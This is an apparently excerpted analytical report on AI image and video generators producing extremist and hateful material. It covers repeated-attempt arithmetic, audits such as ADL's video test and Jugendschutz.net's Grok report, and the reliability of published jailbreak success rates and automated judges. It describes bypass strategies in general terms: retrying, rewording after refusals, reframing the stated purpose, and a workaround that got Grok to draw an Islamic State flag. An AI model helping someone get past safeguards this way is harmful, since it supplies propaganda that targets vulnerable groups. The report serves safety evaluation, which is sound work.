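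The obvious remedy is to check the whole conversation. *SafeMT* (2025), a test of 17 chat models that accept pictures, found that the risk rose with the number of harmful turns and proposed a moderator that examines the full dialogue. This takes more computing time and, as Sabadin and colleagues point out, exposes more of users' ordinary private conversation to analysis. Such a moderator could also wrongly flag a long, legitimate discussion of the Third Reich because it contains many alarming words.

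### Weaker coverage outside English

Developers have more safety data in English than in most other languages. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026), which describes a newer multilingual model for checking text and pictures, cites earlier studies in which safety training centred on English often failed on translated or culturally specific requests. It adds that PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard, two of the better multilingual filters, still deal mainly with text.

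In the hate speech test, the small version of Qwen3Guard missed 15 per cent of the hateful English sentences and between 19 and 72 per cent of those in the ten other languages. The gap Sabadin and colleagues found between the best and worst languages is much too large to be due to chance. They calculated that a filter with the same 10 per cent error rate in ten languages would still show an average gap of 9.2 points if tested on 100 sentences in each.

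The gap between the best-served and worst-served languages grew with larger models. In nine of the languages, the larger Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard were much better than the small model at telling hateful sentences from harmless ones. In the other two, they still performed close to chance, even though PolyGuard had been trained on both languages.

*Lingua-SafetyBench* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images. Most were more vulnerable in less widely supported languages when the harm was in the text. When the harm was in the picture, however, they were on average more vulnerable in the major languages, apparently because they understood the picture and its lettering better. A filter that checks the generated image should be less affected by gaps in language coverage than one that checks the prompt, since most of a picture isn't text. But it could still miss a poster's slogan in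 a language it covers poorly, and the slogan may be the only part that makes the picture propaganda.

### The arithmetic of trying again

Sometimes a user can get past a safeguard by repeating the same request. Image generators normally start each picture from new random noise, so the same prompt produces different pictures. A language model that screens or rewrites requests may also vary its answer, as Villa and colleagues found with DALL·E 3.

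If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, *n* independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is 5 per cent, that chance is 40 per cent after ten attempts and 64 per cent after twenty. It first exceeds 50 per cent at the fourteenth attempt.

The trouble is that published rates, like this 5 per cent, are averages over many requests, and some requests are much harder to get through than others. Suppose half of the requests succeed 10 per cent of the time and the other half never do. The average is still 5 per cent, but at least one of ten attempts at the same request now succeeds in ½ × (1 − 0.9¹⁰), or 33 per cent, of cases. That figure can't exceed 50 per cent, however many times the user tries.

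| How success is distributed (average 5%) | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 20 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every request succeeds 5% of the time | 5% | 40% | 64% | 99% |
| Half succeed 10% of the time, half never | 5% | 33% | 44% | 50% |
| A smooth spread, mostly near zero | 5% | 29% | 41% | 66% |

When requests have different success rates and each rate stays fixed, applying the simple formula to the average rate always overstates the chance that repeated attempts will succeed. The easy requests succeed early, so later attempts go to the harder ones. Mathematically, the chance that all *n* attempts fail, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, is a convex function of *p*, so its average over unequal requests is larger than its value at the average *p*.

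The last row of the table uses a beta distribution, a flexible curve for probabilities, with parameters α = 0.4 and β = 7.6. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, used beta distributions to forecast the success of repeated attacks on text models. They showed that after many attempts, the share of requests that have not yet succeeded shrinks roughly in proportion to *n* to the power −α, where *n* is the number of attempts. A small α means that many requests are nearly impossible, so this share shrinks slowly. From 100 attempts per request, their method predicted the success rate after 1,000 with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. They also found that one attack method could be less successful than another at first but overtake it by the fifteenth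 attempt, so a ranking of methods based on single attempts can be wrong for someone who keeps trying.

The chance of success also depends on whether the user wants a specific image. Someone who insists on one particular poster may have picked one the generator will never produce, which is why the chance over ten attempts is only 33 per cent (second row). If any poster for the movement will do, the user can switch to a new request each time. Each attempt then has the average 5 per cent chance, and the chance of at least one success in ten attempts rises to 40 per cent. Propagandists may often have this flexibility, since a campaign seldom depends on a single image.

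The better of the two versions of ChatGPT Images 2.5 showed forbidden pictures for 1.09 per cent of OpenAI's hostile prompts. If every attempt carried that same independent risk, the chance of getting at least one forbidden picture in ten attempts would be about 10 per cent. But the rate varied by subject, from zero for extremism to 2.86 per cent for a category covering violent and non-violent wrongdoing, so one average doesn't fit every request. For the thinking mode of Images 2.0, OpenAI ran the same prompts more than once and counted 58 forbidden pictures that would have escaped its filters in 6,944 attempts. It published only the total, so the pictures could have come from 58 different prompts, which would mean many requests are slightly risky, or from a handful, which would mean a few are very risky and the rest may be safe. The two cases would need different remedies.

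### What a refusal reveals

Attempts also aren't independent because the user learns from each result which wordings are refused and which produce a picture, even a softened one. Later attempts should therefore have a better chance than the first. If the probability of success started at 5 per cent and rose by one point with each attempt, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 63 per cent of the time, instead of 40 per cent with no rise. The one-point rise is invented, but some attackers do learn from refusals. Reframing a request after a refusal was one of the five families of strategy that Conley and Chang tested.

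A company can make its refusals less informative. Lee and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 refused image requests only through system-level blocks, which return an error or nothing at all, whereas GPT-5 usually explained its refusals of text requests. Even a bare error can reveal something about the system. Villa and colleagues worked out much of DALL·E 3's structure from the timing and wording of its errors. Vague refusals also make things harder for legitimate users. The teacher who wants a 1930s street needs to know whether the flag, the crowd or some stray word caused the problem. Without an explanation, the teacher has to guess, and those guesses look much like attempts to probe the filter.

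## How often do the tools comply when outside testers ask for extremist material?

Few outside groups have measured how often the tools comply. The best figures come from the Anti-Defamation League's 2025 test of four video generators, which complied with between 40 and 100 per cent of requests. For still images, the evidence from 2026 seems to consist of one single-tool audit, which reports no compliance rate, and several tests of other kinds of content.

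### Fifty requests to four video generators

Between 11 August and 6 October 2025, ADL analysts gave the same 50 text prompts to Google's Veo 3 (through Gemini), Hedra's Character-3, and both versions of OpenAI's Sora. They tested Sora 2 in the first week after its release on 30 September.

The prompts, some overt and some in coded language, covered Holocaust denial, antisemitic conspiracy theories, white supremacist slogans, the symbols of little-known extremist groups and references to mass shooters. The analysts recorded whether each tool refused or made a video. The last column below gives a 95 per cent interval, the range of underlying rates that would fit the count reasonably well.

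| Video generator | Refused | Made a video | Compliance rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sora 2 | 30 | 20 | 40% | 28–54% |
| Veo 3 | 10 | 40 | 80% | 67–89% |
| Hedra Character-3 | 2 | 48 | 96% | 87–99% |
| Sora 1 | 0 | 50 | 100% | 93–100% |

These intervals come from Wilson's formula, which works better than the usual approximation when a rate is close to 0 or 100 per cent. For an observed share *p* of *n* requests, the limits are (*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96. With only 50 requests, Sora 2's rate on similar requests could have been anywhere from little more than a quarter to more than half. Measuring it to within 5 percentage points either way would take about 370 requests. The gap between Sora 2 and Veo 3 is still much too large to be due to chance, but the gap between Hedra and Sora 1 could easily be.

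The ADL's press release *New AI Video Generators Produce Antisemitic and Hateful Content* (2025) reports that the tools produced videos "at least 40 percent of the time". That figure is for the strictest of the four tools. Together, the four produced videos for 158 of 200 requests, or 79 per cent.

Three of the tools made a mostly accurate video of the blood libel, the medieval myth that Jews use human blood in rituals, from a request that stated the idea openly. Only Sora 2 refused. The ADL argued that basic testing on antisemitic stereotypes should have caught this failure.

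Other failures probably happened because the tools didn't recognize references to extremist subcultures. All four tools made a cartoon of a child endorsing an online network that glorifies violence and exploits children. Sora 2 added spoken praise that the analysts hadn't requested, and the wording of that praise suggests that the model misinterpreted the network's name as something innocent.

### What counts as failure

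The compliance rate includes every video, however little it resembled the request. For example, one of the ADL's prompts alluded to a terrorist attack partly through a spoken phrase. Sora 1 could not generate sound, but its silent video still counted as compliance. The ADL does not say how many of the 158 videos would have worked as propaganda.

OpenAI reported that Sora 2's safeguards blocked about 97 per cent of forbidden extremist and hateful videos. Its result looks so different from the ADL's partly because OpenAI measured how many videos that already broke its rules were blocked, whereas the ADL measured how many requests led to any video at all. Both figures can therefore be correct. The two organisations may also disagree about which videos are forbidden, especially where the meaning depends on a coded reference.

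OpenAI's later figures for still pictures show how much the result can depend on what counts as a failure. ChatGPT Images 2.0 failed on 2.56 per cent of extremism prompts by OpenAI's measure. The ADL's measure would also count the pictures that OpenAI's grader judged safe, which would raise the figure to about 79.5 per cent, almost the same as Veo 3's.

### Who chose the requests

A confidence interval accounts only for chance variation in a small set of requests. It would be a fair guide to how often the tools comply in real use if the ADL had drawn its prompts at random from everything extremists ask for. Nobody outside the companies has a list of those requests, so the analysts wrote prompts to cover a range of hateful themes.

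Compliance rates depend heavily on the mix of overt and coded requests. A tool that refuses every overt request and complies with every coded one would have a compliance rate of 40 per cent in a test with 20 coded requests out of 50, and 70 per cent in a test with 35. The four video generators all faced the same requests, so their ranking is more reliable than any of the percentages.

OpenAI had an advantage because the ADL had tested Sora earlier in 2025 and shared prompts with the company. Sora 2 later refused several of them, though the ADL doesn't say how many. But even if ten of Sora 2's 30 refusals were due to this advance notice, its compliance rate on the other 40 requests would be 50 per cent, still well below Veo 3's.

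Half of these results are for tools that are no longer available, because OpenAI has closed Sora. According to The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora*, OpenAI shut it down as part of wider cuts to side projects that used a lot of computing power, and has since considered bringing it back. The results for Veo 3 and Hedra are more than a year old.

### Still pictures: one audit and no rate

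Jugendschutz.net's *Grok* (2026) is the closest thing to a 2026 version of the ADL's test for still pictures. Germany's joint federal and state centre for protecting children online published the report in May. It describes tests of xAI's Grok early in the year, both in the version built into the social network X and on the separate website.

Grok readily made pictures with swastikas and SS runes. It often added a swastika when the testers had asked only for a Nazi uniform. It also made a classroom scene with a Holocaust-denial slogan on the board. When the testers asked directly for the flag of the Islamic State, Grok refused and cited its rules on terrorist symbols, but it produced the flag with no warning after they used a simple workaround.

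Jugendschutz.net had tried some of the same requests in the summer of 2025. In June, a request for an SS officer produced a picture without prohibited symbols, even after a follow-up pressed for historical accuracy. In January 2026, the same request led directly to a picture with a swastika. The centre concluded that xAI had apparently loosened Grok's restrictions within about six months. Its examples fit that conclusion, but image generators vary from one attempt to the next, and the centre does not say how often it repeated each picture request, so any single change could be chance. Chance is less likely to explain several changes in the same direction, including one in how Grok handled a text request about Holocaust denial.

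Not all of these pictures would count as failures everywhere. German law restricts the public use of Nazi symbols, though the centre acknowledges that generating such a picture privately is not necessarily a crime. OpenAI's rules can allow a swastika in a neutral historical scene, such as the teacher's 1930s street. The classroom slogan and the Islamic State flag are stronger evidence of failure, because the slogan promotes Holocaust denial and Grok produced the flag picture after identifying the request as a violation.

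The audit can't show whether Grok is worse than its rivals. Jugendschutz.net writes that other image generators refuse to make such pictures or require some effort to circumvent, but it gives no results for them. It also ran one request on ChatGPT and Gemini, and both refused it, but it was for written bullying messages. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) reported Nazi and Islamic State material among pictures Grok had made for users.

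There seems to be no comparable 2026 audit of the image generators in ChatGPT, Gemini or Microsoft's products. This is surprising for such widely used tools, especially since campaigners and researchers have tested the chat models behind them heavily. Between August and October 2025, the ADL held more than 25,000 chats with six language models about antisemitism and extremism, according to the news service JNS. Those chats included questions about existing images but apparently no requests to make any. The ADL's video test, run in the same months, consisted of 200 requests.

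Earlier work does little to fill the gap. The researcher Miron Lakomy tested whether image generators could mass-produce pictures in the style of terrorist propaganda, assessing both their usefulness to terrorists and the strength of their moderation, according to GNET (2024), a research network on extremism and technology. He found that the AI tools of the time offered only limited help with visual propaganda. Those tools often garbled lettering and struggled to follow detailed instructions, so his findings are a poor guide to the tools of late 2026.

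The companies' restrictions on outside safety testing may partly explain the shortage. Testers also have to avoid publishing a collection of working prompts and ready-made propaganda.

### Successes without attempts

CyberWell's *AI-Generated Antisemitism* (2026) starts instead with material that people have posted on five social media platforms. CyberWell, a nonprofit that monitors antisemitism online, verified 307 AI-made antisemitic posts from January 2025 to February 2026. Together they had over 30 million views. About a third glorified, justified or called for violence against Jews.

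The 307 posts CyberWell collected don't show how often the tools refuse, because a refused request leaves no post to find. The posts might have taken 307 attempts or 30,000. They also aren't all pictures. Most appeared on video platforms, and a single AI-made song accounts for a significant share. One Instagram user was responsible for 5.5 per cent of the posts (about 17) and 18.6 per cent of the views, so a few persistent people can shape the totals.

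CyberWell found that the platforms eventually removed 63.5 per cent of the posts overall, ranging from 88.2 per cent on TikTok to 20 per cent on X, though X's figure is based on only about 25 posts. Platforms removed 87.3 per cent of the posts that explicitly glorified, justified or called for violence. The posts that stayed up mostly used mockery, stereotypes or coded language. Removal is a separate safeguard from a tool's refusal to generate the material, and it often came after a post had reached a large audience.

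A press release from CyberWell (2026) names Sora, Veo, Grok and the song generator Suno among the tools people used. It implies that misuse led OpenAI to close Sora, but the full report calls the closure a business decision, which matches The Information's account.

CyberWell reviewed AI companies' published rules but did not test any tools. It found that the rules ban hate in broad terms without explaining what it looks like in practice, and that most don't clearly define which groups they protect. Suno's guidelines were the exception. It also found that the companies disclose little about how they enforce their rules. CyberWell says there is no widely accepted method for testing how antisemitic an AI model is, and it is developing its own. Until testers agree on a method, each has to decide for itself what to ask and what to count.

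### Do newer models refuse more?

Repeating the same requests on newer versions is the most direct way to test whether safeguards have improved. The Brennan Center for Justice, a US law and policy institute, did this with six image generators in 2026, but it tested for election disinformation, not extremist material. In the spring, all six produced fake election pictures. In October, Ahmed and Doyle (2026) reported in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images* that only one company had made real safety improvements.

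*Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that one company improved, two made convincing fakes easier to create, and the rest changed little. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Meta AI, one of the two that got worse, made a fake executive order that it had refused to make in April, although some of the text was garbled. The other, Gemini, no longer put a visible watermark on its pictures. EconoTimes adds that the pictures had become more realistic and still carried an invisible watermark.

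Only ChatGPT improved. In the earlier tests it occasionally produced realistic fakes, but in October it consistently answered requests about election fraud with cartoons. This helps against election fakes, because people are unlikely to mistake a cartoon for a photograph of a crime. It would do much less against extremist propaganda, because memes that celebrate mass killers are often cartoons already, and several of the worst videos in the ADL's test were animations.

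The Brennan Center's tests also found that safeguards differed between modes of the same product, a weakness that could matter for extremist pictures. In the spring, one version of ChatGPT would make a fake government memo only with a label marking it as fictional, and would not remove the label, while the faster version removed it when asked. OpenAI had closed that gap by October. Auditors who test only one mode of ChatGPT may therefore miss a weakness in another.

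Ahmed also found that tools often softened a forbidden scene, making most of it but leaving out the one detail that made it incriminating. In one case, a different company's tool added the missing detail. The first tool's safeguard had arguably worked, so its output could count as a success in a test of that tool alone, even though the user ended up with the forbidden picture.

Evidence on extremist material doesn't show a steady trend either. Sora 2 was clearly stricter than Sora 1 in the ADL's test, but Grok became more permissive between mid-2025 and early 2026. The apparent improvement from ChatGPT Images 2.0 to 2.5 was too small to rule out chance. Whether a newer model is stricter or more permissive depends on what its developer chose to change.

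### The audits side by side

In 2024, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, gave 40 prompts to Midjourney, ChatGPT Plus, DreamStudio and Microsoft's Image Creator. In *Fake Image Factories*, it reported that the tools created election disinformation in 41 per cent of cases. That is almost the same as Sora 2's 40 per cent in the ADL's test, but the similarity can mislead because the older test was about elections.

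The near match between the two rates is a coincidence, because the two groups counted failures differently. Researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024) began with a plain request and then edited it to try to get around the safeguards. They recorded a failure if either approach produced a realistic and misleading picture. Compared with the ADL, they gave each tool more chances to fail, which raises the rate, but used a stricter definition of failure, which lowers it.

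Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) announced a more recent test, though it covered language models and not extremist images. It put almost 2,500 questions based on real terrorist uses to 27 models. The models fully refused 57 per cent of the time, but only about a third of all responses gave an attacker usable help, so some of the remaining 43 per cent were of little value. The organisation warns that a refusal rate is not a safety rating, because the severity of the help matters more than how often a model declines. Changing the stated purpose of a request while leaving its technical content alone raised compliance from 17 to 42 per cent.

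The other audit is by AI or Not (2026), a company that sells tools for detecting AI-made content and so has an interest in alarming results. It obtained fake identity documents in 69 of 75 attempts (92 per cent) across 16 image models. Its prompts were already circulating on social media, presumably because they worked, so the success rate is probably higher than random requests would give. Two of the models refused in their consumer apps but complied through the interface for software developers, so tests through a developer interface may make a consumer tool's safeguards look weaker than they are.

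| Audit | When | Tools | Requests | Counted as failure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADL | August–October 2025 | 4 video generators | 50 per tool, antisemitic, extremist or violent | Any video | 40–100%, depending on the tool |
| Jugendschutz.net | Early 2026, compared with mid-2025 | Grok | Nazi and terrorist symbols, Holocaust denial; number not given | Picture containing the prohibited material | Repeated failures, more than in 2025; no rate |
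| Ahmed and Doyle | Spring and October 2026 | 6 image generators | Election fakes | Convincing fake | 1 company better, 2 worse, the rest little changed |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 2024 | 4 image generators | 40 election prompts, with rewording | Realistic, misleading picture | 41% |
| Tech Against Terrorism | Published July 2026 | 27 language models | Almost 2,500 text questions about terrorism | Usable help for an attacker | About a third |
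| AI or Not | Published June 2026 | 16 image models | 75 attempts at fake identity documents | Realistic document | 92% |

CyberWell is not in the table because it made no requests. Only the first two audits asked for extremist pictures or videos, and only the ADL's gives a rate. Even with that rate, a person or model must judge what each result shows to determine how many videos were really propaganda.

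The ADL found that in autumn 2025 three of four video generators usually produced something in response to a hateful request, while the fourth did so less often. Its figures record one outcome for each request, so they don't show how many attempts a particular piece of propaganda takes. The Center for Countering Digital Hate did allow rewording, but its 41 per cent figure combines plain and edited requests, so it doesn't show how much rewording raised the rate. Jugendschutz.net's Islamic State flag shows that a second approach can succeed after a refusal, but a single case can't establish how often this happens.

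The audits reveal somewhat more about how much skill a user needs. Many of the ADL's prompts relied on specialist knowledge, but the one for the blood libel video did not, and Grok added swastikas that the testers had not explicitly requested. A curious teenager could probably have got the same result in those cases.

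## How far can the published success rates be trusted?

Published attack success rates for one image generator, DALL·E 3, range from zero to almost 86 per cent. *Automated Red Teaming for Text-to-Image Models Through Feedback-Guided Prompt Iteration* (Xu et al., 2025) reports the highest figure. In September 2026, Kharlapenko and colleagues tried three other published methods on the same tool, had people check the pictures, and found no successes. OpenAI may have strengthened the tool's safeguards in between. The researchers also differed in what they asked for, how many pictures they made per request and who judged whether a picture broke the rules, and these choices can change a rate more than the tool does.

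### Per image, per prompt or best of several

Suppose a tester writes ten prompts and generates four pictures from each. Six of the 40 pictures are forbidden, and they come from three prompts. For two of those prompts, the first picture is forbidden.

| Measure | Count | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Per image | 6 of 40 pictures | 15% |
| Per prompt, one picture each | 2 of 10 prompts | 20% |
| Best of four | 3 of 10 prompts | 30% |

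All three rates are correct. The per-image rate is the share of all pictures that are forbidden. The per-prompt rate is the share of prompts that produce a forbidden picture when each gets one try, and the best-of-four rate is the share that produce at least one in four tries. If the ten prompts were reworded requests for two posters, and the tool eventually made both, the tester could also report achieving 100 per cent of the goals.

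A best-of-several rate comes closest to what a persistent user experiences, but it means little without the number of tries. *Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks Against Text-to-Image Safety Filters* (Mustafa, Ye and colleagues, April 2026) reported success rates of up to 74 per cent from simple rewording. However, the prompts sought nudity and violence, and the main comparison used an old open version of Stable Diffusion. The 74 per cent figure counts a prompt as a success if at least one of four pictures succeeded. With one picture per prompt, the rate was 55 per cent. If each attempt had an independent 55 per cent chance, four attempts would have succeeded for 96 per cent of prompts, so some prompts must have been much harder than others.

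The paper also gives 20 success rates for newer tools, including Gemini and Grok, ranging from 49 to 74 per cent and based on 150 attempts for each approach. Four of these rates don't correspond to a whole number of successes, so they are best treated as approximate.

Comparisons between success rates can mislead when the rates are measured differently. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined a study of text models in which a new method scored 89 per cent and an older one 31 per cent. The new method had 392 answers to choose from for each request, while the older one had only one. If each attempt had just a 1 per cent chance of success, 392 independent attempts would produce at least one success 98 per cent of the time, so the new method could have scored higher without being any better.

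Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 unaltered requests to one text model 50 times each. At least one of the 50 answers counted as a success for 83 per cent of the requests. In an earlier study, the best of 17 specialised methods scored 88 per cent on the same model with about 50 tries, although the two studies used different judges. Much of the success attributed to specialised methods may therefore come from repeated tries.

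A large number of pictures can also hide how few requests a test contains. *Red-Teaming Text-to-Image Systems by Rule-based Preference Modeling* (Cao, Miao and colleagues, 2025) reports a 31.33 per cent success rate on DALL·E 3, or 94 of 300 pictures, but all 300 came from ten requests for nudity. Ten different requests might have given a very different rate.

### What the testers asked for

In *FVH-Bench*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) got GPT-Image-2 to comply with about 95 per cent of requests for pictures that are harmful because of what people can do with them, such as forged records or diagrams of dangerous procedures. Hate, extremism and harassment together made up one of their ten subjects. Kharlapenko and colleagues (2026) asked the same model for nudity and got forbidden pictures for about 3 per cent of prompts.

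The 11 generators in that test refused an average of 2.45 per cent of the 669 requests. GPT-Image-2 refused the most, at 5.38 per cent, but its pictures were also the most harmful. Three AI judges scored how fully each picture achieved the harmful aim of the request, and 94.62 per cent of GPT-Image-2's pictures scored above 4 out of 5. Wan 2.7 Image, a Chinese model, refused only 0.45 per cent of requests, but just 16.62 per cent of its pictures scored that high, because it was worse at drawing what the prompt described.

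Some test requests aren't harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues checked ten political prompts from a published set that was supposed to violate providers' policies. They found that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for one prompt, be borderline for seven and be plainly allowed for two. A high success rate on such a set reflects the choice of prompts more than the model's behavior. Tests that request historical pictures of extremism could easily have the same problem.

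### Earlier methods under stricter scoring

*RISE*, a study by Kharlapenko and colleagues at the AI security company White Circle, examined how many reported successes would still count under a stricter check. The company's own staff labeled about 1,300 pictures, covering several tools and kinds of harm, as no or weak violation, borderline, or explicit violation. Only explicit violations counted as successes.

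They then compared these labels with the automatic judges that earlier studies used. NudeNet, a common nudity detector, found only 5 to 24 per cent of the explicit pictures, depending on the image generator. Another judge, InternVL2, found 79 to 95 per cent, but 65 to 81 per cent of the pictures it flagged weren't explicit violations. An attack tuned to get its pictures flagged by such a judge can score well without producing anything forbidden.

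Kharlapenko and colleagues ran Cao and colleagues' method on DALL·E 3 with 33 prompts. It succeeded for 17 of them, or 52 per cent, under the original kind of scoring. Under a stricter automatic judge, which they had checked against the human labels, only 3 of the 990 pictures counted as successes, or 0.3 per cent. The drop is a little smaller than it looks, because the first rate is per prompt and the second is per picture. If the three pictures came from three different prompts, the stricter rate would be 9 per cent of prompts.

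Three older methods reproduced most of their original success on older open models, scoring between 92 and 100 per cent. On DALL·E 3, all three scored zero after human checks. The published results therefore seem to have been real, at least by the original scoring, but they didn't carry over to a better-protected commercial tool.

*RISE* doesn't settle every earlier claim. The ten requests that Cao and colleagues used on DALL·E 3 were not public, so Kharlapenko and colleagues had to use others. They also rebuilt Xu et al.'s method from its description because they found no usable code, although the original abstract says that the code and data are available. They tested the rebuilt version on a system of their own rather than on DALL·E 3, so nobody seems to have directly rechecked the figure of almost 86 per cent.

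White Circle's method did better than earlier methods, but its success rates for nudity were still modest. In the table below, a prompt counts as a success if at least one of three pictures is forbidden. All the tools ran on their default settings.

| Tool | Nudity, automatic judge | Nudity, confirmed by people | Hate, automatic judge | Hate, adjusted for false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 24.4% | 13.3% | 69.9% | 32.9% |
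| Nano Banana 2 | 15.8% | 9.5% | 33.6% | 21.3% |
| GPT-Image-2 | 5.1% | 3.3% | 51.7% | 31.0% |

Among three of the commercial tools, the highest confirmed rate for nudity was 13.3 per cent, in a final stage that used only the approaches that had previously worked best. In the earlier stage, the rate on DALL·E 3 was 5.2 per cent. Each prompt produced three images, so the final rate per image must lie between 4.4 and 13.3 per cent. A fourth tool, Leonardo.ai, had a much higher confirmed rate of 40.1 per cent.

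The low headline rates in *RISE* apply to nudity, the study's main comparison. For hateful and dehumanising pictures, the adjusted rates were about twice as high for Nano Banana 2 and more than nine times as high for GPT-Image-2. The researchers stopped testing DALL·E 3 for hateful images early because such images were so easy to obtain. Citing *RISE* as evidence that current tools rarely fail overlooks the results closest to extremist propaganda.

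### When annotators disagree about hate

The hate results are also the least certain, because the annotators often disagreed about which pictures were hateful. Kharlapenko and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for the agreement that people would reach by chance:

κ = (*P* − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

Here *P* is how often two annotators gave the same picture the same label, averaged over all pairs, and *P*ₑ is how often they would agree if they labelled at random but used each label as often as they actually did. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For 100 pictures that DALL·E 3 made from hate prompts, kappa was 0.24. If the annotators had used the three labels equally often, two of them would agree on 33 per cent of pictures by chance, and a kappa of 0.24 would mean that they actually agreed on about 49 per cent. For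 nudity, kappa was between 0.46 and 0.57.

In those 100 pictures, the annotators' combined labels identified 25 explicit cases of hate. The automatic judge had a recall of 0.84, meaning that it flagged 84 per cent of those cases, and a precision of 0.47, meaning that 47 per cent of its flags were correct. From these figures one can calculate what it did with the whole sample:

| | Judge flagged | Judge did not flag | Total |
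|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit hate, according to people | 21 | 4 | 25 |
| Not explicit hate | about 24 | about 51 | 75 |
| Total | about 45 | about 55 | 100 |

These counts follow from the precision and recall the paper reports, though it doesn't present the counts in this form. Relying on the judge alone would give a rate of about 45 per cent, compared with the 25 per cent that people found.

The researchers corrected for this by multiplying each automatic rate by the judge's precision, which lowered DALL·E 3's rate from 69.9 to 32.9 per cent. This removes false alarms but doesn't add back the cases the judge missed, so the adjusted rates may be somewhat too low. For the two newer tools, the correction also rests on very little evidence. A single annotator checked 30 flagged pictures from GPT-Image-2 and agreed with the judge on 18. With a sample that small, the true precision could plausibly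 be anywhere from 42 to 75 per cent, which would put the success rate between about 22 and 39 per cent, still far above the rate for nudity.

Better instructions might have reduced the disagreement. White Circle's annotators had minimal guidance and no detailed examples. In *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2026) gave eight annotators written guidelines describing each level of severity, and kappa for hate speech was 0.61. But their images came from open models with the external filters switched off and from deliberately blatant prompts, so more of them were probably easy to judge. Even then, the annotators disagreed over a rally with British flags, because a national flag isn't hateful in itself and they had to guess what the crowd stood for. All eight had a Greek cultural background, and a British group might have disagreed less,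 or differently.

In the same study, people judged 46.0 per cent of the pictures from hate prompts to be at least mildly hateful. Counting only the moderate and extreme ones lowers the rate to 27.6 per cent. The choice of threshold is especially important for borderline extremist content, because much of it would fall into the mild group.

### Errors that change the ranking

A judge's mistakes don't necessarily cancel out when testers compare tools. Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the success rate that a judge will report on average:

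reported rate = TPR × *α* + FPR × (1 − *α*)

The true success rate is *α*. TPR is the true positive rate (recall), and FPR is the false positive rate, the share of acceptable results that the judge wrongly flags. In the paper's example, two systems both have a true success rate of 50 per cent, and the judge is right about 80 per cent of the results from each. But the measured rate is 46 per cent for the first system and 60 per cent for the second, because the judge misses more violations on the first and makes more false alarms on the second.

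False alarms matter most when a tool rarely fails. In the hate sample from *RISE*, the judge flagged about 32 per cent of the pictures that weren't explicit violations. With the same error rates, the measured failure rate would be about 34 per cent for a tool that actually failed 5 per cent of the time. The distortion would probably be smaller in ordinary testing, because deliberate attacks are likely to produce many near misses.

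Giakoumoglou and colleagues found a similar problem with Amazon's moderation tool, Rekognition. It flagged 18.7 per cent of the pictures that FLUX.1-dev made from hate prompts and 10.8 per cent of those from Stable Diffusion 3.5, which makes FLUX look considerably worse. When people labelled 50 pictures from each model, they judged 62 per cent of the FLUX pictures and 70 per cent of the Stable Diffusion pictures to be hateful. That difference could be due to chance, but it doesn't support Rekognition's ranking.

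A tester who used Rekognition, OpenAI's moderation tool or Google's ShieldGemma 2 as the only judge would make an image generator look much safer than it is. Rekognition found only 6.8 per cent of the hateful pictures in the human-labelled set, though everything it flagged as hateful had been labelled so by people. OpenAI's tool found 4.3 per cent, counting flags of any kind because it has no category for hateful images. *Going PLACES* (2026), a study of image safety in the Global South, found that ShieldGemma 2 passed 55.87 per cent of the pictures that people had labelled as hate symbols, hate groups or harassment.

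The choice of judge matters for other content too. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) compared three automatic judges with human labels on 400 pictures, and the judges matched the labels 59.0, 73.5 and 89.2 per cent of the time. In White Circle's tests, GPT-4.1 refused to score 242 of 582 pictures, all of them from attempts to obtain sexual content.

Breaking the decision into smaller questions seems to help a model recognise harmful pictures. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5.4 check separately whether a picture contained relevant content, whether the harm was substantive and whether the picture supported it, with an exception for context that made it harmless. The model found 90.8 per cent of 500 harmful pictures this way, compared with 62.6 per cent when it made a single overall judgement. Neither method flagged any of 200 harmless pictures. Only a minority of the test concerned hate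 or extremism, so the method still needs to be tested separately on pictures whose meaning depends on an obscure symbol.

### Testers' interests and what they can publish

Everyone who publishes these rates has some stake in the results. Security companies sell testing or protection, so alarming results can bring them customers. White Circle also had a reason to make competing methods look weak, although its strict scoring nearly halved its own best result for nudity, from 24.4 to 13.3 per cent. Campaign groups want companies or governments to act, and they may choose broad definitions of failure, as the ADL did when it counted any video as a failure. Academic researchers have an incentive to report that a new attack beats the last one.

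Companies that test their own products have the opposite incentive. They can also see what outsiders can't, including the pictures their filters block, so their figures can be more detailed. But small grading errors can change the failure rate substantially. In OpenAI's test of ChatGPT Images 2.0, the automated grader classified 76.9 per cent of the results from extremism prompts as safe pictures. If it was wrong about one in 20 of those, the failure rate would rise from 2.56 to about 6.4 per cent.

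Chouldechova and colleagues all work for Microsoft, which sells an image generator and might welcome doubts about published success rates. That interest doesn't make their result wrong, and anyone can check their arithmetic. Claims about hateful pictures are much harder to check when nobody else can see the pictures.

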